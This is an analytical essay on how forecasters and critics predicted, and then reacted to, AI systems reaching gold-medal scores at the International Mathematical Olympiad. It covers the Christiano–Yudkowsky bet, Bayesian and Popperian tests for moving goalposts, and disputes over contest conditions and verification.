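In 2021 Selsam wrote that the project was "still a long way from being able to even state geometry problems" in Lean. That obstacle, which worried the founders, has largely gone. *MechGeo* (2026) takes the 2026 contest's geometry problem from English to a checked proof. Claude Opus 4.8 translated the problem into an intermediate language, a program turned that into a Lean statement, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in 82 minutes with 569 lines of Lean.

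### The AIMO Prize and the open-source question on Metaculus

The AIMO Prize, launched in November 2023, kept the Grand Challenge's demand for openness but dropped Lean. According to *About the Prize*, an AI must read the problems in the same form as the students and write solutions that people can read, which an expert panel will mark by normal olympiad standards. The first model to reach gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition will win $5 million. Its makers must follow a protocol for sharing it publicly by the time the prize is awarded, a looser deadline than the Grand Challenge's. The organisers had higher hopes for what a win would mean, writing that the prize could represent "a new Turing Test".

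The 2025 systems failed the Grand Challenge on format but would have met the prize's format rule. They did not qualify for the prize because their makers had not entered them in an approved competition or shared them.

By late 2026 there was no sign that anyone had won the grand prize, though the organisers had held contests for smaller sums. On 1 December 2025 a thread on the Lean forum, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), noted that open models of limited size had already solved 38 of the 50 problems in the third contest. First place was worth about $270,000, but a score of 47 would have raised that to nearly $1.6 million. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest closer to its original terms, with six IMO-style problems and experts to mark the proofs. It admits only models built on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish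 their training data as well as their weights, so Kimi K3 and DeepSeek are excluded however well they do at the IMO.

The forecasting site Metaculus also made openness a condition in its question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened in March 2021. The question's 296 forecasters estimated a date of 15 August 2026, a month after the contest in which the Nemotron system scored 30 points. The estimate was close if that system counts as open-source.

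The open-source condition also makes old forecasts easy to misread. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* asked why real-money markets were at only 30 per cent when Manifold, which uses play money, was at 70. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, it would be wrong to quote the 30 per cent as the odds that any AI would win gold, because the open-source condition was harder to meet.

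### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-documented forecast came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 IMO, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, and in November 2021 they looked for a question on which their predictions for the next few years differed. They settled on the IMO, and Christiano published the terms in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

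Yudkowsky immediately objected to the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement, which sounded to him like a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction count as false even though the capability existed. The bet therefore omitted that requirement.

They kept score in bits. When two people forecast the same event, the one who gave the higher probability to what actually happened earns the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A gold would therefore earn Yudkowsky

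log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and no gold would earn Christiano

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Christiano stood to gain so little because 92 and 84 per cent are nearly the same forecast. The two payoffs would balance if the real chance of a gold were about 11.6 per cent.

One bit means somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano wrote this at first, then moved it to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One reader suggested a factor of 1.05 instead of 2. The smaller figure seems more accurate, since Yudkowsky had also thought a gold unlikely, with odds of about five to one against.

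Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano listed his conditions for conceding in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market about the bet. Proofs could be formal or in natural language. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and could earn no partial credit. Its makers had to choose the software and its settings before seeing the problems. They could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, but the system itself could try many approaches and pick one by an automatic rule. He expected companies to mark their own results and would accept their marking if it looked defensible.

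This last term matters for OpenAI's result, which the IMO did not grade. Critics complained about that afterwards, but Christiano had said in advance that he would not. By the companies' accounts, both systems met his terms. Each produced five complete solutions, so each reached 35 points without partial credit.

The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its price jumped to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement, and a reader of Christiano's original post wrote that this seemed "pretty close to 'EY wins'". A later comment there reports that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", while another reader admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement had been about. The market page lists 9 December as the resolution date. The published record of the resolution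 is thin, but it shows no sign of a dispute.

#### The hardest problem

Christiano also gave only a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and this time no AI did. To avoid arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

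In 2025 the rule picks problem 6, the tiling problem, which both gold-scoring systems left unsolved. The year before is more awkward. Problem 3 of 2024 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so the rule picks problem 3, and Google DeepMind's system failed to solve it. But the same system did solve problem 6, the hardest of that year for the students. Without the rule, Christiano might have had to argue about whether he had lost. (AlphaProof had also run far past the students' time limit, so he could have objected to that as well.)

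The rule reflects Christiano's belief that machines would find ad hoc combinatorics much harder than algebra or geometry, regardless of what students found hard. He was right for 2024 and 2025, but he earned no bits for it because Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem.

A reader of the 2022 post came close to predicting the eventual result. He had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. Using the 2015 IMO paper as an example, he argued that the five easier problems were of kinds that suited a machine, so a specialised AI might score 35 points without being anywhere near solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, two systems scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was again combinatorics. He was wrong only about the kind of system, as both were general language models.

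#### What Christiano said a gold would change

He had also written down how a gold would change his other forecasts. His probability for transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might rise from 25 to 40 per cent. His probability for a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in what AI can do, might rise from 30 to 50 per cent. If an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, the increases would be somewhat smaller, and a silver or bronze would not change his forecasts.

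The 2025 result was the lesser case. His own terms required him to revise his view substantively, but by less than the headline figures implied, and he had not said how much less.

Christiano also said that a gold would mostly test "a particular intuition" he had about a field in which he had never worked. He thought it would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete, because few had invested in theorem proving. Many critics made similar points after July 2025, but Christiano's are much harder to dismiss as an excuse because he made them three years earlier and also stated what he would learn from a gold.

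### What other forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks it covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold when it did, and domain experts gave it 8.6 per cent.

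The table also lists a measure of surprise for each forecast, the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability. The difference in surprise between two rows is the credit one forecaster earns over the other.

| Forecaster | When | Probability of gold | Surprise at a gold, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 |
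| Domain experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | at least 16% | at most 2.6 |
| Manifold market | Just before the 2025 contest | 45% | 1.2 |

Christiano's forecast was almost the same as the experts', and the superforecasters had the worst score in the table. Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, nearly three times his margin over Christiano. The market's figure is not comparable with the others because its traders had seen the 2024 silver-medal score.

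The superforecasters' error fits a pattern in their forecasts about AI. Across four AI questions, including the IMO, they assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, while the domain experts assigned 24.6 per cent. The error was not a general distrust of technology, since participants in the same tournament expected clean hydrogen to get cheap much faster than it did. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The result is therefore a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI benchmarks, but hardly about anything else.

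People who worked on the technology were also surprised. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled in the discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* that his doctoral adviser had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. He predicted 30 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems far easier than the IMO, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said that a colleague had asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would get IMO gold, and he had thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

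One commenter in the discussion thread wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and should not change the mind of anyone who had paid attention. Another answered with the market, which had stood at about 40 per cent before the announcement. The price had even fallen over the previous months, from around 85. (The first commenter turned out to have bought shares in "yes" at something like 20 per cent, so he at least had earned the remark.)

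Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made the boldest forecast of an AI gold, giving AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance. Nearly all of that came from a scenario in which the 2025 exam had few hard combinatorics problems and AlphaProof worked through the rest. The exam was indeed easy for a machine, apart from problem 6, but general language models won the gold. Epoch AI had also written down beforehand what each outcome would mean. A gold for AlphaProof "might tell us nothing", whereas a gold or silver for a language model would be a sign of improvement. After the contest, Epoch AI concluded that it had learned little about progress from the golds, because AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the other five. It therefore read less into a language model's gold than its earlier article had suggested it would, although it had warned from the start that everything would depend on which problems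 came up.

### Marcus's bar and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Gary Marcus set thresholds other than the olympiad. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be unable to do by 2029, and in December 2024 he made another with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that runs to the end of 2027. Both include the same mathematical task, turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, written in ordinary language, into a form that a computer can check. Both also list tasks outside mathematics, so this one cannot settle either bet alone.

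Formalising published proofs is a better threshold than a medal in one respect: the proofs skip steps, lean on decades of earlier work, and aren't chosen to fit a syllabus. By 2026 AI systems had begun to formalise such material. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in January Aristotle formalised in Lean several proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro had found for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though mathematicians generally regarded these problems as relatively easy.

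A far larger case came in early September 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof fills 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running on its Claude models wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, which it builds on. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument published by three other mathematicians, and a researcher occasionally guided them on what to do next, with comments such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

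Buzzard had started his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024. Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* says that the work was expected to take at least five years and that the result startled researchers in the field. But Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, says the result "hardly caused a stir" because so much else had happened that summer. Buzzard called the proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

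The result does not show that Marcus's bar has been met. His bar requires a system to handle "arbitrary" proofs, and this was one very hard proof of a theorem that Anthropic chose. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the successful run used about six billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Buzzard called the result "a big step towards" automatic formalisation of the modern literature, so he did not think that goal had been reached.

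The cost seems to be falling. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three consumer subscriptions to formalise, in three days, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. On Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems to prove in Lean, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports a leading score of 251 out of 304. Lean-Eval requires a system to find a proof as well as formalise it, so the 53 failures do not count directly against the system on Marcus's task, but they show that no system could yet be relied on for every theorem. Marcus had not lost on this item by October 2026, with more than a year left on the second bet and about three years on the first, but he was in much more danger of losing than in 2024.

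A proof that Lean accepts is also not quite guaranteed to be correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a bug that made Lean accept a tiny invalid proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since written a fix. Nothing here suggests that Claude's proof exploits the bug, but nobody is going to read its 13 million lines, so confidence in it depends on the checker.

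### Whether the people who set the bar later rejected it

Most of the people who had set out criteria in advance did not change them after AI won gold. Selsam had said in 2021 that a win in natural language would count. According to the only available account, Christiano conceded on terms he had published before the contest. Yudkowsky had argued against the open-source rule when leaving it out could only have helped him, but he had given his reason in 2021, long before anyone knew that the winning systems would be closed. Gowers, an adviser to the AIMO Prize, had welcomed the silver-medal result and withdrawn a doubt because of it.

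Terence Tao, another Fields medallist who advises the prize, raised an objection in July 2025. According to a summary in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, he wanted anyone who compares AI with human contestants to state their methods in advance. This objection concerns how companies took the test and doesn't undermine the test itself.

Buzzard comes closest to being an exception. He had belonged to the Grand Challenge team, but by the spring of 2025 he was dismissing olympiad problems as "born solved". He announced this change of mind about how much the contest matters before the gold. In the quoted remarks from 2019 and 2020, he never claimed that winning it would make a machine a mathematician. He also remained an adviser to the AIMO Prize, which still offers $5 million for the same achievement.

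Marcus and Davis had not set olympiad gold as a threshold, so they cannot be accused of abandoning it. Their standard for mathematics, written down three years before the gold, was the formalisation of published proofs. People who say "the sceptics" moved the goalposts often combine one group's threshold with another group's objection.

Enthusiasts also dropped some of the terms. Wei's announcement said OpenAI had achieved "a longstanding grand challenge in AI". The 2019 Grand Challenge required a system that anyone could download and run before the contest began, but OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Selsam's 2021 remarks give OpenAI a good defence on capability, but not on reproducibility, which he had hoped the winning system would offer.

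## How to tell a refinement from a goalpost shift

Few people wrote down thresholds before July 2025, and most of those who did kept to them. Many other critics spoke up only after the gold-medal scores, so nobody can check their objections against an earlier promise. A critic who calls the contest the wrong test may have noticed something true about it, or may be looking for a way to avoid changing his mind, and he might use the same words in either case. Five questions help to tell which he is doing:

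1. Did anyone make the objection before the result?
2. Would its author have treated failure as evidence?
3. Is there a reason for it that does not depend on who won?
4. Does its author name an outcome that would satisfy it?
5. Did the author honour it when that outcome came?

A refinement is a change to a test or claim that has a reason independent of the result and commits its author to a new prediction. A goalpost shift is a change made because a machine has met the old standard, without such a reason or commitment. The independent reason and the new prediction matter most. The reason is more likely to be sincere if the author proposed the change early, treats failure even-handedly and has kept their word in the past.

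### Chess and the AI effect

Complaints that critics of AI move the goalposts long predate the olympiad results. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think*, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" answered, "That's not thinking". Daring Fireball (2016), a technology blog, quotes her remark under the heading "The AI Effect", the usual name for this pattern. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

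In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck wrote that the central issue was a "social, not scientific, definition" of thinking, and she connected the dispute with intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence. That may explain why some people object, but it cannot show that their objections are wrong. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an explanation that does not depend on wounded pride. He argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most people think creativity needs a magical gift that nobody can explain, and also think that people can explain anything a machine does. Together, these beliefs imply that no machine can be creative. If an engineer built a machine that composed symphonies and explained how it worked, people with these beliefs would take the explanation as proof that the symphonies took no creativity.

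Chess is the standard example of the AI effect. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a prediction from Hofstadter's book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Such a program might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

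Davis, who would later criticise the claims made for AlphaGeometry 2, was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won. He already considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved", because a program built on very narrow principles could beat almost anyone and would soon beat everyone. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It never will, because bishops move diagonally.)

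Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's prediction and also gave people a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. Its design showed that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else. Those who had thought otherwise were right to drop the test, as long as they admitted they had been wrong about what chess requires.

Davis's review is less convincing about what the match meant. He wrote that in a deeper sense Kasparov's win proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, found the machine's weakness and exploited it. But he added that even if a later program overcame this ability, the essential point about the power of abstraction would remain. He deserves credit for saying in advance that a human loss would not count against his view, but the position is inconsistent. If the point about abstraction holds whoever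 wins at chess, Kasparov's win did not support it either.

### Why evidence has to work in both directions

A simple calculation shows what is wrong with counting only one outcome. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will soon do research mathematics. She gives AI a 90 per cent chance of gold at the IMO if it will soon do research, and a 30 per cent chance if it won't. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

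Now imagine 100 possible futures that match her opinions. AI soon does research mathematics in 20 of them, and 18 of those 20 include a gold. It does not in the other 80, but 24 of those include a gold too. That makes 42 futures with a gold and 58 without, so her new probabilities should be

P(research | gold) = 18/42 ≈ 43%

P(research | no gold) = 2/58 ≈ 3.4%.

Weighting each by the chance of reaching it gives her starting point again:

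0.42 × 18/42 + 0.58 × 2/58 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 20%.

This is true for any choice of numbers. If she expected the result to raise her probability on average, she would have reason to raise it before the contest. The possible rise times the chance of a gold must therefore equal the possible fall times the chance of no gold. If either change is zero, the other must be zero too. So a critic who says that gold is no evidence about research must also have held that failure would be no evidence. He cannot consistently have cited AI's earlier failures at olympiad problems as evidence that research was far off.

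Many critics make the weaker claim that gold is only slight evidence that AI will soon do research. A critic can consistently say this and also hold that failure would have been strong evidence against it, but only if he expected gold. Suppose he initially put the chance that AI would soon do research at 20 per cent, and the chance of gold at 95 per cent if it would and 85 per cent if it wouldn't. Gold then raises his 20 per cent to about 22, while no gold lowers it to about 8. Someone with these opinions must have given gold an 87 per cent chance beforehand.

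A critic who thought gold unlikely is in the opposite position. In 2022 superforecasters gave it a probability of 2.3 per cent. If a critic who shared that estimate counts the result as evidence about research, a gold must move his opinion roughly 42 times as far as no gold would have.

Few people write down how they would respond to each outcome, as Christiano did. For everyone else, the best guide is how they treated earlier failures.

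Some critics do say that no performance would count. An essay in The American Scholar starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that the computer "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its author concludes that computers will keep producing feats that look like thinking, and that critics will go on denying that they think. This position is consistent, and nobody can fairly accuse the author of moving the goalposts, because no feat would be enough. But a computer's failure could not support the position either, and it does not help predict what AI will be able to do next.

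### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

The best-known source for the demand that a critic name an outcome in advance is *Science*, a lecture the philosopher Karl Popper gave in Cambridge in 1953 (Popper, 1957). He contrasted Einstein's theory of gravitation with theories that could explain anything. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars near the sun seem slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers found this effect in 1919, but if they had looked and found no such effect, the theory would have been false.

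Popper conceded that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption ad hoc (for that purpose alone) or by reinterpreting the theory. But he thought that saving it this way meant "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status". In his view, real support could come only from attempts to refute the theory, and people had to agree beforehand which observations would refute it. In an extract from his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, reproduced in Conjectures and Refutations' *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), he mentions another way to save a theory, "changing ad hoc a definition". McCorduck accused critics of AI of doing this with the word "thinking".

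Some rescues are good, and Popper's warning is not enough to identify the bad ones. *Hypothesis That Saves the Day* explains the difficulty using the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem's argument that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, only together with other assumptions. When the prediction fails, they cannot tell by logic alone which part is wrong. Suppose a doubter believed in 2024 that olympiad gold takes insight, that machines have none, and that the contest would test them fairly. The gold shows that at least one of these beliefs is false, but not which one. He can decide that gold takes no insight, or that the test was unfair, without breaking any rule of logic.

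Imre Lakatos (1969), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed a test for whether changes made to rescue a theory are good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his approach a "radical revision" of Popper's criterion. Lakatos judged a series of changes to a theory, which he called a problem shift. A problem shift is theoretically progressive if each new version of the theory predicts an unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

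The discovery of Neptune is a standard example of a good rescue. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the path implied by Newton's theory and what they knew of the solar system. Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was another planet. They did so only after the prediction had failed, but their hypothesis gave the planet's approximate mass and orbit, so astronomers could look for it, and they found it.

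By this standard, a doubter who decides that olympiad gold takes no insight should say which mathematical task does, and predict that machines will fail at it for a stated period. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, he has still refined his claim, provided he admits the error. Lakatos's test is whether the revised theory makes successful predictions, whereas the last of the five questions is whether its author keeps his word.

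### What a test score can show

Psychologists met a similar problem when they tried to measure constructs, which are qualities such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out what evidence a tester needs before interpreting a score as a measure of a construct. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

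Whether the IMO is a valid test depends on what is being inferred from the result. A score of 35 is direct evidence that a system can solve many olympiad problems. Concluding that it has mathematical insight, or will soon do research, takes further evidence, which may support one of these conclusions and not the other. A critic who rejects an inference from the contest should therefore say which one.

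When a prediction based on a test fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. Someone surprised by the AI golds can likewise decide that olympiad problems do not measure mathematical ability, that he was wrong about machines, or that the companies ran the contest under unsuitable conditions. Cronbach and Meehl accept any of these in principle, but they warn against "a posteriori rationalizations" and require "a fresh body of data", not just a clever argument about the old result, to support a new interpretation of a test.

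One of their examples shows how to find an independent reason for distrusting a test. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves her thinking in school, the test is still a somewhat valid measure of intellectual functioning. If it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure. AI developers can likewise train systems for olympiad problems. A critic can check whether this training also improves the systems' other mathematical work, and can decide beforehand how to interpret either result.

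*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model's scores on them should agree to some extent, which measurement theorists call convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires those scores to be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If AI olympiad scores bore little relation to scores on other mathematics tests, that would be a good reason to doubt that the contest measures general mathematical ability, regardless of who had won.

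People also often give the same word different meanings. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who defines aggressiveness as open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Similarly, people who disputed whether AlphaGeometry 2's solutions were creative meant different things by "creative".

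Vague claims about what tests measure are common in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. About 78 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. The critics are therefore right to ask for evidence when somebody claims that a score demonstrates reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl also put the burden of proof on the test when somebody wants to use it in practice.

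Exams written for people can also mislead when AI systems take them. Bean and colleagues cite the AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a language model will handle larger ones. This is a good objection because it applies whether the model passes or fails, and it can be tested by changing the numbers.

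### Late objections and other people's thresholds

These questions may seem unfair to a critic who objects only after the result, since sometimes he could not have objected earlier. Nobody outside the organisers' circle could have complained before the 2025 contest that five of its six problems were of easy or medium difficulty, because they had not seen the problems. Many people likewise learned something new about chess from Deep Blue. A late objection is suspicious only if the critic could have raised it earlier and had an occasion to do so.

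Under the probability calculation, a critic may reasonably change his estimate when he learns more about the system that won gold and the paper it was set. But he must let those details raise his estimate as well as lower it. If he discounts the 2025 scores because the paper suited machines, he should give more weight to a perfect score on the 2026 paper, which human contestants found harder, provided independent graders confirm it.

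The questions apply to one author at a time, so nobody is judged against a threshold that only other sceptics had set.

People can accept a threshold without announcing it. Suppose a sceptic argued in April 2025 that language models could not reason, and cited their dismal scores on that year's USAMO as proof. He was treating olympiad problems as a test of reasoning. If he said in July that such problems do not test reasoning, he would need to explain what he had learned since April. A sceptic who had said nothing about contests before July would have no change of mind to explain, but he could not claim to have foreseen anything either.

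### When enthusiasts shift

Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by claiming more from a success than they had said it would show. They are also liable to count every success as confirmation. Popper illustrated this habit with a story about Alfred Adler, the psychologist known for his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now count this case as part of that experience too.

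The 2025 golds soon prompted a large claim of this kind. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reports that Andrew Lampinen, a Google DeepMind researcher, saw the wins as part of a "long-term shift" bringing AI closer to human intelligence. He contrasted systems that reason in ordinary language with those that rely on formal symbols, and said the formal approach "gets things precisely backwards about real intelligence".

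The contest gives this view only weak support. Harmonic's system, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems, and a supporter of formal methods could equally have claimed that as a victory. The Decoder does not report Lampinen saying beforehand what he would have concluded if the language models had failed. If he would have blamed the training or waited for the next model, the calculation applies to him as well as to the sceptics, and the models' success should hardly have raised his confidence.

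The AIMO Prize's organisers compared their prize to the Turing test before any AI had won gold. They could repeat the comparison after a win without moving the goalposts, but they would still need evidence that it was right.

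## The objection that the contest conditions were not comparable

When the companies announced their scores in July 2025, Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, objected to the way people were reading the results. He wrote in a thread on Mastodon that an AI's capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how its makers report what it did. He said people are tempted to treat capability instead as a single quantity, so that a task is either within an AI's reach or beyond it.

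Tao explained the objection using the example of a team of six students and their leader. At the real contest, the students may not communicate with the leader or one another. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Tao's whole thread, which lists seven changes that would make the contest easier. The students would still produce the solutions under any of these changes, but Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of them.

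The table sets his changes beside what the two companies said about their systems.

| Tao's change to the students' contest | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem, or a machine that speeds up their time | Students' time limit; amount of computing not disclosed | Students' time limit; amount of computing not disclosed |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier form | No | No |
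| Students may use calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | No tools or internet | Access to a collection of solved problems |
| The six students work together on each problem | Not disclosed | The model explored and combined several solutions in parallel |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | No hints mentioned | General hints on IMO problems in the instructions |
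| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Not disclosed | The model settled on a final answer after combining several |
| The leader silently withdraws a team that has no good solution | No formal rule against it | No formal rule against it |

The time limit is only a partial guide to how much computation a model used. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model thinks for hours, but the amount of computation in those hours depends on how many processors are running. Tao anticipated this problem when he imagined a "time acceleration machine" that gives the students months or years to work while the invigilators wait four and a half hours.

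Google's collection of solved problems is harder to judge. The company said it had given Gemini "access" to the solutions, which could mean either that the model learned from them in training, as students do, or that it could consult them during the exam. Brown said OpenAI's model did not look anything up while it worked. Mowshowitz thought Google's special preparation was still far less than human contestants put in.

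### What picking the best answer can do

In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, discussed the sixth change. She wrote that models often generate many solutions and grade them to select the strongest, as if several students worked separately and then handed in only the best solution.

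A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a student has an even chance of solving each of five problems. She solves all five with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Now take six such students who work independently, and a leader who always recognises a correct proof. The team misses a problem only if all six students fail, which has a probability of 1/64. Its chance of solving all five is therefore

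(63/64)⁵ ≈ 92%.

Real models gain less from extra attempts if those attempts fail in the same way, as they often did on the 2025 USAMO. A leader who picked scripts at random would also bring the team back down to 3 per cent, so much of the skill is in choosing the right script. That skill belongs to the model if it chooses among its own attempts, but to the company's staff if they choose.

The terms of Paul Christiano's bet made the same distinction, since they let a system choose among its attempts but did not let its makers choose for it. Each company published one answer for each problem its system solved. OpenAI did not explain how its model arrived at that answer, so outsiders have to trust that nobody on the staff picked it from several attempts.

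Tao's last change, the silent withdrawal, is the hardest to rule out. The IMO publishes students' scores even when they are zero, but a company whose system had failed in 2025 could have said nothing. If enough companies had tried, one might have succeeded by luck, but this is unlikely because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic all solved the same five problems. Not every company hid a lower score either, since Riehl reports that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, announced a silver-level result with four problems solved.

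According to Alexander Wei, OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6. If so, the model itself decided to submit nothing. Students can also leave a page blank, and they lose no marks for a bad attempt.

### What the IMO vouched for

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, made two statements that seem to conflict. He confirmed Google's 35 points and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects", according to *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). But the Australian organisers referred The Sizzle to another statement, quoted in *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), in which he said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computing the companies had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

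Both statements can be true, because the first is about the proofs and the second is about how the systems produced them. IMO coordinators could read Google's answers and find them correct without knowing whether somebody had helped produce them. Their grading is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but it does not address Tao's objection.

Even careful critics confused the two. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus (2025) and his co-author Ernest Davis wrote that Google's system ran under the IMO's supervision. That is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's statement, or with the note in Google's own announcement that the IMO had not reviewed the process. They also wrote that OpenAI had not claimed to have worked under the students' conditions, but Wei had claimed this in his first post, which Willison (2025) recorded that day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance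 on the International Math Olympiad*.

OpenAI both ran the test and used its own graders, which is a larger problem for the comparison, though its proofs are public.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused a separate dispute. According to Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, the developers who cooperated with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing before 28 July. Brown replied that the IMO had approached OpenAI only about a contest in Lean, which OpenAI had declined, and that an IMO board member had later asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI did wait, but according to one grader's account in *IMO 2025*, it announced its result less than an hour after the ceremony. Google published its result on 21 July. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said it had permission to do so.

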